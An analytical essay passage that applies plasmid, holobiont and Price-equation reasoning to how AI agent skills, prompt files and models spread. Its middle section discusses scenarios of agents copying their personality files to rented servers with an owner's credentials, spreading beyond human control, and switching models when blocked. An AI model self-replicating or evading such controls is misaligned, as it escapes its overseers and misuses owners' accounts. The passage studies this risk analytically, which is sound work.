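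Conflict does not explain everything unusual about organelle inheritance, however. Most species inherit mitochondria from one parent, and one explanation is that this prevents conflict between the two parents' mitochondria. Radzvilavicius, in *Beyond the “selfish mitochondrion” theory of uniparental inheritance*, argues that newer models offer a more general explanation, in which inheritance from one parent affects how mutations are distributed among cells and therefore how well selection can act. Separate copying makes conflict possible, but one still has to show that it occurred.

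### How plasmids spread

Organelles almost always pass from parent to offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. A plasmid is a small loop of DNA, separate from the bacterial chromosome, that replicates inside the cell. Daughter cells can inherit it when the cell divides, but many plasmids can also pass to a neighbouring cell through direct contact (conjugation), while the donor keeps its own copy. This is horizontal transmission, because the recipient need not descend from the donor or even belong to the same species.

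Plasmids can help a bacterium, often by carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. When no antibiotic is present, they tend to be a burden, because the cell uses energy to copy the DNA and make its products. A daughter cell can also fail to inherit the plasmid. If a cell has n copies and they scatter at random between its two daughters, the probability that one daughter gets none is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 8 for four copies and 1 in 512 for ten. Extra copies make loss rarer but increase the burden on the cell, so according to *Modeling the ecology of parasitic plasmids*, a plasmid that depends on transfer does best with a moderate number.

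Some plasmids carry an addiction module, a pair of genes for a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote. A cell with the plasmid keeps making the antidote. A daughter cell without the plasmid still contains some toxin but soon runs out of antidote, so it dies or stops growing. The module removes plasmid-free cells that would otherwise outgrow the carriers, but it doesn't prevent cells from losing the plasmid.

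Stewart and Levin (1977), in *The Population Biology of Bacterial Plasmids*, worked out mathematically when a plasmid that spreads by conjugation can establish itself. One of their settings is a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow while liquid and cells wash out at the same rate. Before the plasmid arrives, the bacteria settle at a density N, where they multiply exactly as fast as they wash out, at a rate w. Now add a few cells with the plasmid. They multiply more slowly, at w − c, where c is the cost of carrying it. They wash out at w like all the others. Some of their descendants lose the plasmid, at a rate τ. But they also convert plasmid-free cells into carriers, and if cells meet at random, each carrier does this at a rate γN, where γ measures how readily the plasmid transfers. Adding these up gives

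growth rate of carriers = (w − c) − w − τ + γN = γN − c − τ

The washout rate cancels, and the plasmid spreads when it is rare if

γN > c + τ

In words, the transfer rate times the available recipients must exceed the cost plus the loss.

In a worked example from *Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids, Population Dynamics, and the Conditions for Establishing and Maintaining CRISPR-Mediated Adaptive Immunity in Bacteria*, bacteria with the plasmid grow 5% more slowly and the flow rate is 0.2, so c is 0.01. The loss rate is 0.001 and there are 100 million plasmid-free cells in each millilitre. The threshold for γ is then 0.011 divided by 100 million, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimates of real transfer rates collected in *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* range from about 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ in comparable units, so some plasmids would be far above this threshold and others far below it.

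Biologists have disagreed about how often plasmids that burden their hosts meet the condition in nature. Stewart and Levin found that plasmids could persist at high frequencies over a broad range of values, even when their genes did not benefit the host. They later extended the model to plasmids that lack their own transfer machinery. *Mathematical Models of Plasmid Population Dynamics* reports that the conditions for persistence are stricter for these plasmids, and that those that burden their hosts need periods when their genes are useful. Lili, Britton and Feil (2007), in *The Persistence of Parasitic Plasmids*, revisited the equations and concluded that even purely parasitic plasmids can persist much more easily than previously thought, with their numbers rising and falling in cycles.

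Bergstrom, Lipsitch and Levin (2000), in *Natural selection, infectious transfer, and the existence conditions for bacterial plasmids*, gave a reason why useful genes might stay on plasmids. If a gene is useful only now and then, a plasmid can carry it back and forth between strains that need it at different times. It can also carry the gene into a strain that is replacing all the others. Similarly, when owners switch to a popular new model, they can reinstall a skill and keep using it, but a trick that only the old weights had learned goes out of use with those weights.

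### A skill as a plasmid

To apply the condition to an agent skill, suppose that ten out of 1,000 agents have the skill.

- **Transfer is 0.20 a month.** Owners see the skill at work in other people's agents and install it, at a rate of one new installation a month for every five agents that have it, as long as almost no one else has it yet.
- **The cost is 0.05.** The skill makes agents slower, and each month this leads owners to delete five in every hundred agents that carry it. They replace them with new agents that lack it, so the total stays at 1,000.
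- **Removal is 0.10.** In another ten in every hundred, owners keep the agent and delete the skill.

Nearly all agents can still receive the skill, so each month it gains 0.20 installations and loses 0.15 for every agent that has it. The number of agents with the skill grows by about 5% a month, although each of them would be better off without it. Growth slows as fewer agents are left to receive it. When a quarter of the agents have the skill, the gain falls to 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, which equals the loss, so the number stops growing at 250.

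Small changes to the numbers can reverse the outcome:

| Change | Transfer × share of agents available | Cost + removal | What happens while the skill is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.15 | Grows 5% a month |
| Only 60% of agents can run it | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.15 | Shrinks 3% a month |
| Removal falls to 0.04 | 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.20 | 0.09 | Grows 11% a month |
| No transfer, but owners clone agents with it more often (cost of −0.12) | 0 | −0.02 | Grows 2% a month |

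In the last row, the skill spreads vertically because people copy the whole agent. *Nasty Viruses, Costly Plasmids* notes that a resistance plasmid can likewise spread without any transfer when the antibiotic is present, if cells rarely lose the plasmid. The same skill may well spread both vertically and by transfer, so a count of the agents that have it would not show how much of the spread came from each.

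The calculation supports the view that parts are separate replicators, because it contains no term for the success of any model. The skill can become common while every model's share of the population stays the same. Still, the skill need not burden every model equally. *Variability of plasmid fitness effects contributes to plasmid persistence in bacterial communities* describes a resistance plasmid whose effect on growth differs between the bacteria that carry it, and uses the measured differences in a version of Stewart and Levin's mathematical model. A skill that wastes one model's time might save another's. Averaging the burden across models could then hide that the skill survives mainly on the models it suits.

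Skills might face a trade-off that biologists have found in plasmids. Conjugation takes energy, so a plasmid that transfers more often should slow its host's growth and leave fewer copies through cell division. Paul Turner, Vaughn Cooper and Richard Lenski tested this in 1998 by letting plasmids evolve with their bacterial hosts for 500 generations in environments with different numbers of plasmid-free cells to infect. Host fitness fell where the transfer rate rose, consistent with the trade-off. The density of potential hosts had no significant effect on the transfer rate, although they had expected plasmids to evolve higher rates where potential hosts were more abundant.

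For most skills, though, there is no reason to expect the trade-off. A conjugative plasmid carries the genes for its own transfer apparatus, and running that apparatus is part of the burden on the host. A typical skill contains no instructions for copying itself. An owner or installer copies it, which puts no burden on the agent. The features that lead an owner to keep a skill are also likely to lead other people to install it, so vertical and horizontal transmission may rise together. A skill that adds an advertisement for itself to every message the agent sends would be more like a conjugative plasmid. It might gain installations from the advertisements and lose some because owners find them annoying.

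Ordinary skills are closer to plasmids that need something else to move them. *The kinetics of transfer of nonconjugative plasmids by mobilizing conjugative factors* (Levin and Rice, 1980) is a study of plasmids that cannot transfer themselves but can move between cells with the help of a conjugative plasmid. Skills get this help from the scaffold's installation system or from a website that lists skills for download.

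A website of this kind changes the mathematics, because plasmids pass from carrier to recipient, so their transfer rate depends on how many carriers there are. If owners find the skill on the website instead, installations may depend only on how prominently it appears there. Suppose the listing brings in 15 new installations a month, however many agents already have the skill, and cost and removal still add up to 0.15. Then the skill settles at 100 agents, because 15% of 100 is 15. There is no longer a threshold, and even a very bad skill persists at a low level while the listing stays up. (If the site ranks skills by number of downloads, popularity affects transfer again, and something like a threshold may return.)

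Skills also compete less than plasmids do in some ecological models, because installing one skill in an agent rarely prevents another from being installed. *Ecological theory sheds light on plasmid diversity and dynamics* describes a model in which plasmids transfer only to plasmid-free bacteria, so a cell infected by one plasmid is unavailable to the others.

A skill could create something like plasmid addiction by storing the owner's notes in a format that only it can read. The owner might then keep the skill to avoid losing the notes. This lock-in directly reduces removal, as in the third row of the table, whereas a toxin acts on cells that have already lost the plasmid. The effect on the number of copies is similar, because in both cases a replicator persists for a reason unrelated to helping its host.

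### Personality files and interchangeable components

The clearest statement of this view for AI agents is eggsyntax's *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post about the possibility of agents like OpenClaw's spreading out of control. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 KB. The scaffold is free to download and the model is available over the internet, so an agent needs to take only these files with it.

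In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a hosting company. The agent uses her login details to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies SOUL.md and the other personality files, and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality. Copying the weights would be much harder. Eggsyntax puts a model of 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte, which would take more than nine days to upload over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second. Even if the agent's notes and history brought its text files to a megabyte, they would upload in about a second.

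New variants arise whenever the model adds something to the personality files or the history. Eggsyntax expects that once agents copy themselves often enough, those that are best at spreading will become more common. The agents would not form separate species, because the files can "promiscuously split and combine". If a company blocked them, they could switch to another company's model. On this account, a single lineage of personality files can run through many sets of weights, but the capabilities of those weights limit what the files can evolve to do.

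Eggsyntax describes weight replication as a more dangerous possibility that requires more advanced models, and so expects personality files to spread first. This is close to the co-replicator view, in which several parts of one agent can replicate, but at very different speeds. However, the personality files spread as a bundle, which supports treating them as one replicator of about 50 KB rather than treating each file as a separate replicator.

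The post is weak evidence that selection already works this way. It describes a mechanism and a risk but doesn't document any population of agents that has evolved. The project that prompted it, Moltbunker, claimed to offer agents a place to run without human control, and eggsyntax thinks it was probably a cryptocurrency scam. In the BobClaw example, Alice decided to make the copy and the model and scaffold carried it out, so the contents of the files didn't affect whether they were copied. The files would be more like a conjugative plasmid if SOUL.md told the agent to make copies and the model did so, because changing the text could then change the number of copies.

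The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a broader version of the argument in a paper on "evolvable AI", published in *PNAS* in April 2026. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines the term as AI systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". It mentions evolutionary searches for better prompts and better models as examples of a trend in this direction. Under this definition, a component can evolve whether people control reproduction (the paper's "breeder" scenarios) or have lost control of it.

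The three draw on the way bacteria acquire resistance. A bacterium can take up a gene that a different lineage has already evolved, instead of waiting for the right mutation. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they argue that a language model could go further by predicting which function it lacks, then finding and incorporating code that provides it. New components would be plug-and-play. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, adds in its account of the paper that such systems could pass on traits they acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations.

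OpenClaw's skills already show that agents can take in components from elsewhere. For skills to evolve in their own right, they also need the heredity, variation and differential reproduction that Dalla Riva requires of models. A model that writes new code for each problem and then discards it would become more capable, but the code would have no descendants. The variation can be designed, since selection can act on deliberate changes as well as accidental ones.

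To keep evolvable AI under control, the paper proposes treating "model variants as genetic material" and restricting replication. This proposal fits poorly with the paper's emphasis on components. If "model" means only the weights, a restriction on copying them would not affect an agent that keeps the same hosted model and picks up a new skill, or BobClaw, which did not need a copy of the weights to reproduce.

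Szathmáry also worked on major transitions in evolution, in which things that once replicated independently come to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. On the standard account, for example, the ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that another cell engulfed, and over time they lost much of their DNA and the ability to live alone. The parts of an agent depend on each other much less. Wilson and colleagues put four other models behind the same persona and rules, and all of those agents ran. If prompt files came to work only with the weights they were written for, and people began to copy the two together, the agent would look more like a cell with mitochondria and less like a bacterium that can pick up and lose plasmids.

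## The view that the combination of parts is what selection acts on

On a third view, selection acts on the combination of weights, prompt, scaffold and tools, because the combination is what succeeds or fails. An owner tries an agent on real work and keeps it if the work gets done. Treating each part as a separate replicator leaves out this choice. The United Nations University post *the lobster in the machine* (2026) calls OpenClaw historic because anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could now use an agent without writing code. Such a user has little reason to compare two versions of AGENTS.md or to know which model is answering.

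The view also rests on the claim that a part's value depends on the parts it is combined with. A rule that makes the agent read three reference files before every task may improve the results of a model that keeps track of long texts and worsen those of a model that doesn't. A joking persona may suit a scaffold that sends short chat messages but not one that writes reports. Anyone who runs several models in several scaffolds can measure these interaction effects. Where they are large, it makes little sense to ask how good a model is by itself.

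The third view is distinct from the other two only if combinations produce further combinations like themselves. On all three views, owners judge whole agents, but they could do so and still copy the parts individually.

### Whether the thing that replicates includes the model

In the comments under *Personality Self-Replicators*, one commenter asked eggsyntax to change the name. The commenter said that OpenClaw bots are "scaffolded systems" of code, memory, prompts and persona, whereas a persona or character is usually a product of prompt and weights together. The commenter listed four things that could each replicate, by different routes and with different fidelity: the weights, a character, a single conversation with its accumulated context, and a whole scaffolded system.

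Eggsyntax replied that "scaffolded system" would be misleading because the term includes the model, while the agent needs to copy only its identity files. People had often misunderstood this.

Another participant wanted to distinguish the prompted part of a character from the part that comes from fine-tuning. Claude, for example, has a fairly limited range of characters whatever the prompt. An agent like the one eggsyntax describes can rewrite its prompt at will, but it probably can't usefully fine-tune the frontier model it runs on. But it can switch to a different model almost as easily as it changes its prompt.

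I think eggsyntax is right about what must be copied to start a new agent. I'm less sure what has to stay the same for the new agent to count as a copy. If Claude keeps much of its manner under most prompts, the same files will produce a noticeably different agent on another company's model, and only the files will have replicated. The model also affects whether the agent works. One commenter who used OpenClaw for research tasks in early 2026 thought it needed a long-context frontier model, such as Opus 4.6, to be effective, but eggsyntax expected more models, including open ones, to become good enough.

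So an agent may depend completely on a part it never passes on, if each new agent can get that part elsewhere. Biologists have argued since 2008 about what this kind of dependence implies.

### The dispute over holobionts

A holobiont is an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it, and its hologenome is all of their genes. A cow cannot digest grass without the microbes in its rumen, the first chamber of its stomach. The mealybug *Planococcus*, a sap-feeding insect, has cells that contain one species of bacterium, which in turn contains another. None of the three can make the amino acid phenylalanine alone, because the insect supplies one of the enzymes needed, the outer bacterium five and the inner bacterium three.

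Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg and Eugene Rosenberg argued in 2008 that the holobiont with its hologenome should count as "the unit of natural selection in evolution". They thought the hologenome passed between generations "with reasonable accuracy". *Microbes Drive Evolution of Animals and Plants* (Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg, 2016) more modestly calls the holobiont "a level of selection", which allows for other levels.

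Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, object that most microbes do not pass from parent to offspring with their host. They accept that some do, such as *Buchnera*, a bacterium that provides nutrients to aphids. A mother aphid passes it directly to her young, so *Buchnera* that make their host more fertile leave more descendants. The aphid has also evolved special ways to house and transmit the bacterium. But many gut microbes come from food, the surroundings or unrelated animals, and some species are so widespread elsewhere that what happens in one host's gut may hardly affect their evolution.

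They also warn against inferring a shared history from a good fit. Showerheads have characteristic communities of microbes because only some waterborne species can live there, but showerheads and microbes have not evolved together. A host can also adapt to microbes that do not adapt to it, much as many plants use day length as a signal to flower. The vertebrate gut needs bacteria to develop normally, but the bacteria didn't necessarily evolve to help it. Similarly, an agent's owner may spend months adjusting AGENTS.md to a model's habits. The file would then fit the model well, although nobody had changed the model in response to the file.

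Douglas and Werren (2016), in *Holes in the Hologenome*, prefer to describe a host and its microbes as an ecological community, whose members range from parasites to helpful partners and arrive by many routes. They argue that a hologenome can evolve as a unit only if the partners stay together with high fidelity. Particular pairs may do so, but that is not enough to make the host and everything living in it a unit.

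Roughgarden, Gilbert and colleagues reply to both critiques in *Holobionts as Units of Selection and a Model of Their Population Dynamics* (2017). Their reply depends on the distinctions drawn by Elisabeth Lloyd, a co-author, who separated the four questions about units of selection. Critics who ask how microbes are passed on are asking whether the holobiont reproduces, which is a separate question from whether it is an interactor, meaning that it meets the environment as a whole. When researchers replaced one strain of *Buchnera* in pea aphids with another, the aphids' success in the heat changed greatly. This is evidence about the holobiont as an interactor, regardless of how the aphids acquired the bacteria.

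The reply also disputes the claim that hosts pass on few of their microbes. In one study of mothers and babies, at least 72% of the genetic markers that identified the mother's strains of gut bacteria also appeared in the newborn. Most of the mother's strains found in the babies at four days were still there at a year. Other strains appeared later, and the researchers could not tell whether these had been there all along in small numbers or had come from outside.

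The most useful comparison for agents is the bobtail squid, whose partner *Vibrio fischeri* glows in the squid's light organ. Young squid hatch at dusk without the bacteria. Adults release large numbers of *V. fischeri* into the water every day at dawn, and some enter the hatchling's light organ through pores. Only bacteria that emit light can maintain a stable association there. The combination therefore has to form again in every generation, and Roughgarden and colleagues describe the holobiont as "reconstituted faithfully, though not necessarily exactly".

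Moran and Sloan had already mentioned the squid as a case that seems to involve selection on the hologenome. They suspect that such cases are stable because hosts have evolved ways to keep selfish microbes out. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often reassembly works and what biologists should assume before they have evidence. Moran and Sloan would assume no joint selection until there is evidence for it, which also seems a sensible starting point for agents.

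Roughgarden and colleagues' mathematical model distinguishes resident microbes, which hosts pass down, from transient ones, which each new host picks up from free-living populations. A young host may have the same transient microbes as its parent, but only because both got them from the same source. In a summary titled *The holobiont as a unit of selection*, the same group accepts that a holobiont with horizontally acquired microbes "would not be a unit of selection in the sense of a reproducer".

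Roughgarden, in *Holobiont Evolution*, later proposed that horizontal transmission can amount to "collective inheritance", in which the pool of microbes in the environment is like the pool of eggs and sperm for nuclear genes. Successful hosts contribute more microbes to the pool, and all the young hosts draw from it. The population can then change through selection on holobionts even if no young host especially resembles its own parent. Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, however, considers direct passage from parent to offspring a key factor, because without it a microbe's success is less closely tied to its host's. *The hologenome concept and its implications for animal breeding*, a recent review, describes the question as still under debate and notes that the answer may depend on the case.

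### What a combination must do to be a unit

Three conditions for a combination to be a unit in its own right can be extracted from this dispute:

- The combination recurs. An arrangement that exists once, for a short time, cannot become more common.
- Its success depends on the pairing. If each part contributes the same amount whatever its partners, one can usually predict the outcome from the parts alone.
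- Offspring combinations resemble their parent combinations more than they resemble the rest of the population. Without the comparison, a resemblance that comes from a shared source would count as inheritance.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which selection on a combination overcame selection on its parts. Two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* differed only in a marker that made one glow red and the other green. The experimenters set up communities in 60 small wells, each with equal numbers of the two strains, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities, started two new ones from each with samples of about 100 cells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the green strain, which grows slightly faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds,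 but the mixture survived when they chose the yellowest communities.

No single cell is yellow, so the experimenters were selecting a property of the mixture. The third condition held only weakly at first, because a sample of 100 cells can differ a good deal from the community it came from, and the two strains had not evolved any interaction that would restore the balance. Selection compensated by removing the worst mixtures in each round. Rainey predicts that continued selection would favour interactions that make offspring communities more like their parents, but the experiment didn't run long enough to show this. The experiment also depended on people moving the cells in mixed samples. If they had grown each strain separately and mixed new batches in fixed proportions, every community would have started out yellow without inheriting anything from earlier yellow communities.

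The conditions also affect one another. Roughgarden and colleagues describe genetic models by Drown and others in which selection brings well-matched hosts and microbes together, while horizontal transmission separates them. Matches last if selection creates them faster than horizontal transmission breaks them up, and they withstand more of it when the match has a stronger effect on fitness. In these models, genes that cause partners to be transmitted together can spread even when only about 1% of transmission is initially vertical, as long as the match affects fitness.

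Something similar could happen with agents, although no genes would be involved. Someone who publishes a workspace can pass on the pairing by adding a line that recommends a model. If the files work much better with that model, people who follow the recommendation will get better agents and may share the files, including the recommendation, more often. The weights would stay on the provider's servers throughout. (Biologists who require a reproducer to pass on some of its own material would not call this reproduction, but they would have to say the same of any copied file.)

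### Three agents

A vendor's product may have fixed weights, prompt and scaffold, while an open scaffold accepts any model and a personal agent's owner may change models every month.

| Agent | Does the combination recur? | Does success depend on the pairing? | Do offspring combinations resemble their parents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's fixed product | Yes, in every installation | Possibly, but sales cannot show it | Yes within a release, only partly between releases |
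| Open scaffold, any model | Popular pairings do | Probably for some pairings | Only if people copy the model setting too |
| Personal agent, new model monthly | Hardly | Perhaps, while each pairing lasts | Usually not |

The combination view fits the vendor's product best. When a satisfied customer recommends it, the next customer receives the same weights, prompt and scaffold. If two such products compete, one whole bundle becomes more common, and a poor prompt can spread because it comes with good weights. The second condition is hard to check because the vendor never sells the parts separately. Someone has to separate them, as Devarajan and colleagues did when they ran OpenAI's model in Anthropic's harness.

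The second condition matters less here than it did for the bacteria, as long as nobody takes the product apart. Like the genome of an asexual organism, one release of the product is a single large replicator even if its parts contribute independently. But all installations of a release are identical, so selection has no variation to act on until there is another release or a rival product. And if the vendor puts new weights into the same scaffold twice a year, the scaffold has the longer line of descent.

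With an open scaffold such as OpenClaw, the owner chooses the model. Two friends may both run it with Gemini 2.5 Flash because one copied the other's configuration, or because each independently picked a cheap and well-known model. The combination is inherited only in the first case. In the second, the model is like a transient microbe picked up from a shared pool. Both cases look the same in a count of agents. OpenClaw also lacks the squid's means of keeping unsuitable partners out. A scaffold that tested every model and refused to run those that failed would reassemble a similar agent for each new owner much more reliably.

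Roughgarden's collective inheritance may describe this population better than descent from one agent to another. Suppose owners find one model unreliable in OpenClaw and switch to a second. Reviews and setup guides start to recommend the second, and new owners choose it. The success of existing combinations has changed which combinations are common, although no new owner copied an agent. I would still hesitate to call any particular pairing of model and scaffold a unit of selection. People also use the same models in other scaffolds or with none, and their choices affect the pool that new owners choose from, so a model can become the usual choice for reasons unrelated to how well it works in OpenClaw.

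Andrej Karpathy's interest in these agents illustrates a looser version of the view. *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the AI researcher bought a Mac Mini to experiment with "Claws", his word for OpenClaw and similar systems. He was wary of running OpenClaw itself but loved the concept, and he mentioned NanoClaw, an alternative with a core of about 4,000 lines of code. If many people think as he does, the general arrangement could spread even as individual scaffolds are replaced. Godfrey-Smith's account of evolution requires only that offspring resemble their parents, so it could accommodate this, but selection would no longer be for any particular combination of files.

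The personal agent fits this view worst. Its January combination is gone by February, and a friend who clones the workspace in March will probably run it on a different model. The pairing may matter a great deal while it lasts; the agent might muddle its reminders all through March, for example. But the owner will respond by trying another model or rewriting a rule, which changes one part and leaves the others. After a year and twelve models, the remaining rules will mostly be ones that work tolerably well with any of the models. Selection has therefore acted on the rules, and the models were part of their environment.

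Models of holobionts suggest that the speed of reproduction matters. *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations* cites work by van Vliet and Doebeli in which microbes evolve traits that help the host but reduce their own fitness, provided that host generations are short and vertical inheritance is high. The personal agent meets neither condition. For the pairing to spread, the agent would have to be copied within the month, with the model setting included. An owner who cloned a successful set-up for ten colleagues on the day it first worked would come much closer to meeting both conditions.

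### When a part arises inside the agent

Agents also make new parts themselves. The Bau Lab guide describes agents that install tools they need, fix bugs they encounter and write down what they learn. Whether such an addition becomes part of a larger unit depends on whether it is copied along with the rest of the agent.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes transitions in which a lineage generates a component from within, whereas most accounts of major transitions start with independent lineages that merge. For selection to act on the combination, the component must become reliably incorporated into the system that links parents to offspring, and the resulting composite must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits as a whole. Rainey applies this condition to humans with AI, where the component is a technology that humans made. Applying it to the parts of a software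 agent extends the argument.

For humans, Rainey imagines institutions that give every child an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. How the systems are passed on matters more than the device, because pairs of human and AI have a line of descent if children's systems carry over settings and information from their parents' systems. An AI system that only persists and improves does not meet the condition, even if it changes which people have the most children. Likewise, the personal agent with its monthly models can improve for years without leaving descendants.

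An OpenClaw agent might write a skill for sorting its owner's invoices. Cloning the workspace copies the skill only if the agent saved it there, so whether the skill meets the condition about reliable incorporation depends on which folder it is in. Even a skill in the workspace may only be an addition to an existing bundle. Rainey makes this point about duplicated genes, which arise inside a genome and can change an organism considerably but remain components of the same individual.

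The skill could also spread separately if other owners installed it without copying anything else from the agent that wrote it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* gives the biological example of transmissible cancer, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. These began as cells in one animal's body and now pass between animals as a lineage of their own. A useful skill need not harm anyone, but its success would likewise no longer depend on the agent it came from.

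Rainey's example of a business comes closest to a deployed agent. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company encoded its routines, training and decisions in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to another city, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Market competition could then favour companies whose systems produce successful descendants. The new company needs staff, but it hires them locally, and they may previously have worked for a competitor. The model has the same position in eggsyntax's account of BobClaw.

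## How to calculate which part selection acts on

When some agents leave more copies than others, the shares of models and prompts in the population change. The three views differ on which of those changes selection caused directly. Biologists account for such changes with an equation that George Price published in 1970.

### The equation for one part

To use the equation, choose a part, such as a prompt p, and give each agent a number z, which is 1 if the agent carries p and 0 if it doesn't. The average of z over all the agents, z̄, is then p's share of the population. Each agent also has a number w, the copies it leaves by the end of the period. An agent that its owner keeps but never clones leaves one copy, namely itself, and an agent that its owner deletes leaves none. The average of w is w̄. If the copies carry the same parts as the originals, then

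Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where Δz̄ is the change in p's share. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is the average of w × z minus the product w̄ × z̄. It is positive if agents with p leave more copies on average than agents without it, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no difference.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the selection term from the definition of a share. Suppose agents of type i make up a fraction q_i of the population and each leaves w_i copies, with a population average of w̄. Their fraction afterwards is q_i × w_i / w̄, a change of q_i × (w_i / w̄ − 1). Multiplying each type's change by its trait value z and adding up the results gives the change in the average trait value z̄, which equals Cov(w, z) / w̄.

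Dividing by w̄ removes the effect of overall population growth, as *On the use and abuse of Price equation concepts in ecology* (2018) explains. If every agent left twice as many copies, the covariance and w̄ would both double, and p's share would still change by the same amount.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, lists four things that a user of the equation has to specify: the unit, the arena, the character and the target of selection. Here the unit is an agent, the arena is the population of agents, the character is carrying p, and the target is the number of copies. To ask about model A instead, or about the pairing of A with p, one changes only the character. (So calling the agent the "unit" in this sense leaves open which of its parts selection favours.)

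### Three populations of a hundred agents

The following cases use invented numbers. Each population has 100 agents, and each agent runs model A or B with prompt p or q. "Matched" agents run A with p or B with q.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start: Ap, Aq, Bp, Bq | 40, 10, 10, 40 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Which agents leave 1.5 copies (others leave 1.0) | All with p | All with p | Ap and Bq |
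| Agents afterwards: Ap, Aq, Bp, Bq | 60, 10, 15, 40 | 37.5, 25, 37.5, 25 | 37.5, 25, 25, 37.5 |
| Share of p | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 50% |
| Share of A | 50% to 56% | 50% to 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Share of matched agents | 80% to 80% | 50% to 50% | 50% to 60% |

The half agents are averages. In every case the hundred agents leave 125 copies, so w̄ is 1.25.

In Case 1, half the agents have p and leave 1.5 copies each, so the average of w × z is 0.75. Subtracting 1.25 × 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.125, and dividing that by 1.25 gives 0.10, so p gains ten percentage points. For model A, the average of w × z is 0.70 and the covariance is 0.075, so A gains six points. But A is a hitchhiker. It doesn't affect how many copies an agent leaves, since agents with p leave 1.5 copies on either model, and it gains only because 40 of its 50 agents have p.

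The covariance for A includes this borrowed success, and a regression can separate it out. Following a method that biologists call path analysis or contextual analysis, Frank writes success as a sum of effects. For the agents, this is

w = a + b_A × z_A + b_p × z_p + e

where a is a constant, z_A and z_p record whether an agent has A and p, and e is whatever the sum fails to explain. The number b_A is the difference that A makes when the prompt is the same, and b_p is the difference that p makes when the model is the same. Putting this into Price's equation gives

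w̄ × (change in A's share) = b_A × Var(z_A) + b_p × Cov(z_A, z_p)

The variance of z_A, Var(z_A), is 0.25 when half the agents run A. In Case 1, b_A is zero and b_p is 0.5. A and p occur together in 40% of agents, compared with 25% expected by chance, so Cov(z_A, z_p) is 0.15. The right-hand side is 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Because the first term is zero, all six points of A's gain come from the hitchhiking term.

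The regression can separate the effect of A from the effect of p only because 20 agents have unusual pairings. If fifty agents ran A with p and fifty ran B with q, z_A and z_p would be identical. An effect of 0.5 for A would then fit the data exactly as well as 0.5 for p, or 0.25 for each.

Case 2 has the same success rates as Case 1 but pairs the parts evenly. A agents are now no more likely than B agents to have p, so Cov(z_A, z_p) is zero. Prompt p still rises to 60%, but A stays at 50%.

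In Case 3, p helps agents that run A and harms those that run B, relative to q. Averaged over both models, p makes no difference, and averaged over p and q, neither does A. Both covariances are therefore zero, even though some agents leave 1.5 times as many copies as others. Price's equation still holds. As Gardner points out, it does not assume that effects add up, and a straight line gives the right change in a part's share even when it fits the individual agents badly. Selection did increase the share of matched agents. If z records whether an agent is matched, the covariance is 0.125, and that share rises by ten percentage points.

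The result for the single parts in Case 3 depends on the parts starting in exact balance. If p had started at 60%, still evenly spread over the two models, A would have risen from 50% to 52% because the prompt that suits it was more common. A part's average effect is specific to a population and can change when the other parts change.

### Why exchange of parts matters

On the weights-only view, one model should gain share whichever prompt it runs with. An evenly paired population should then look like Case 2 with models and prompts swapped, so that model A reaches 60% and prompt p stays at 50%. Case 2 itself fits the view that each part is a replicator, because the prompt keeps its advantage on both models. That view also allows models and prompts to have separate effects at the same time. Case 3 fits the combination view, as long as people copy each pairing as a whole.

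Case 1 is much less informative because A and p both become more common, and the pairing of A with p also rises, from 40% to 48%. Someone who tracks only models, only prompts or only whole agents would find apparent evidence that selection acts on whatever they tracked. Most real populations probably resemble Case 1, since people tend to copy popular prompts along with popular models.

Exchanging parts creates the unusual pairings that the regression needs, and enough exchange turns a population like Case 1 into one like Case 2 or Case 3. Biologists rely on this kind of exchange too. George Williams defined a gene as "that which separates and recombines with appreciable frequency" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

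Exchange also affects what selection can preserve. Suppose that after each round of copying, owners re-pair all models and prompts at random. In Case 2, p keeps its 60%, and the average number of copies in the next round rises from 1.25 to 1.30. In Case 3, A and p are still at 50%, so random pairing returns the matched agents to 50% and the average falls back to 1.25. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) attributes similar reasoning to the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Mating and recombination break up combinations of genes but leave the frequency of each gene unchanged, so Fisher counted only changes in gene frequency as the direct effect of natural selection and treated everything else as context.

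Complete re-pairing is an extreme case, and a good combination can survive partial re-pairing, as it can with matched hosts and microbes. If owners re-paired only a fifth of the agents after each round of Case 3, the share of matched agents would climb to about 76% and stay there. If they re-paired half, it would settle at about 59%. Both figures assume that A and p remain at 50%.

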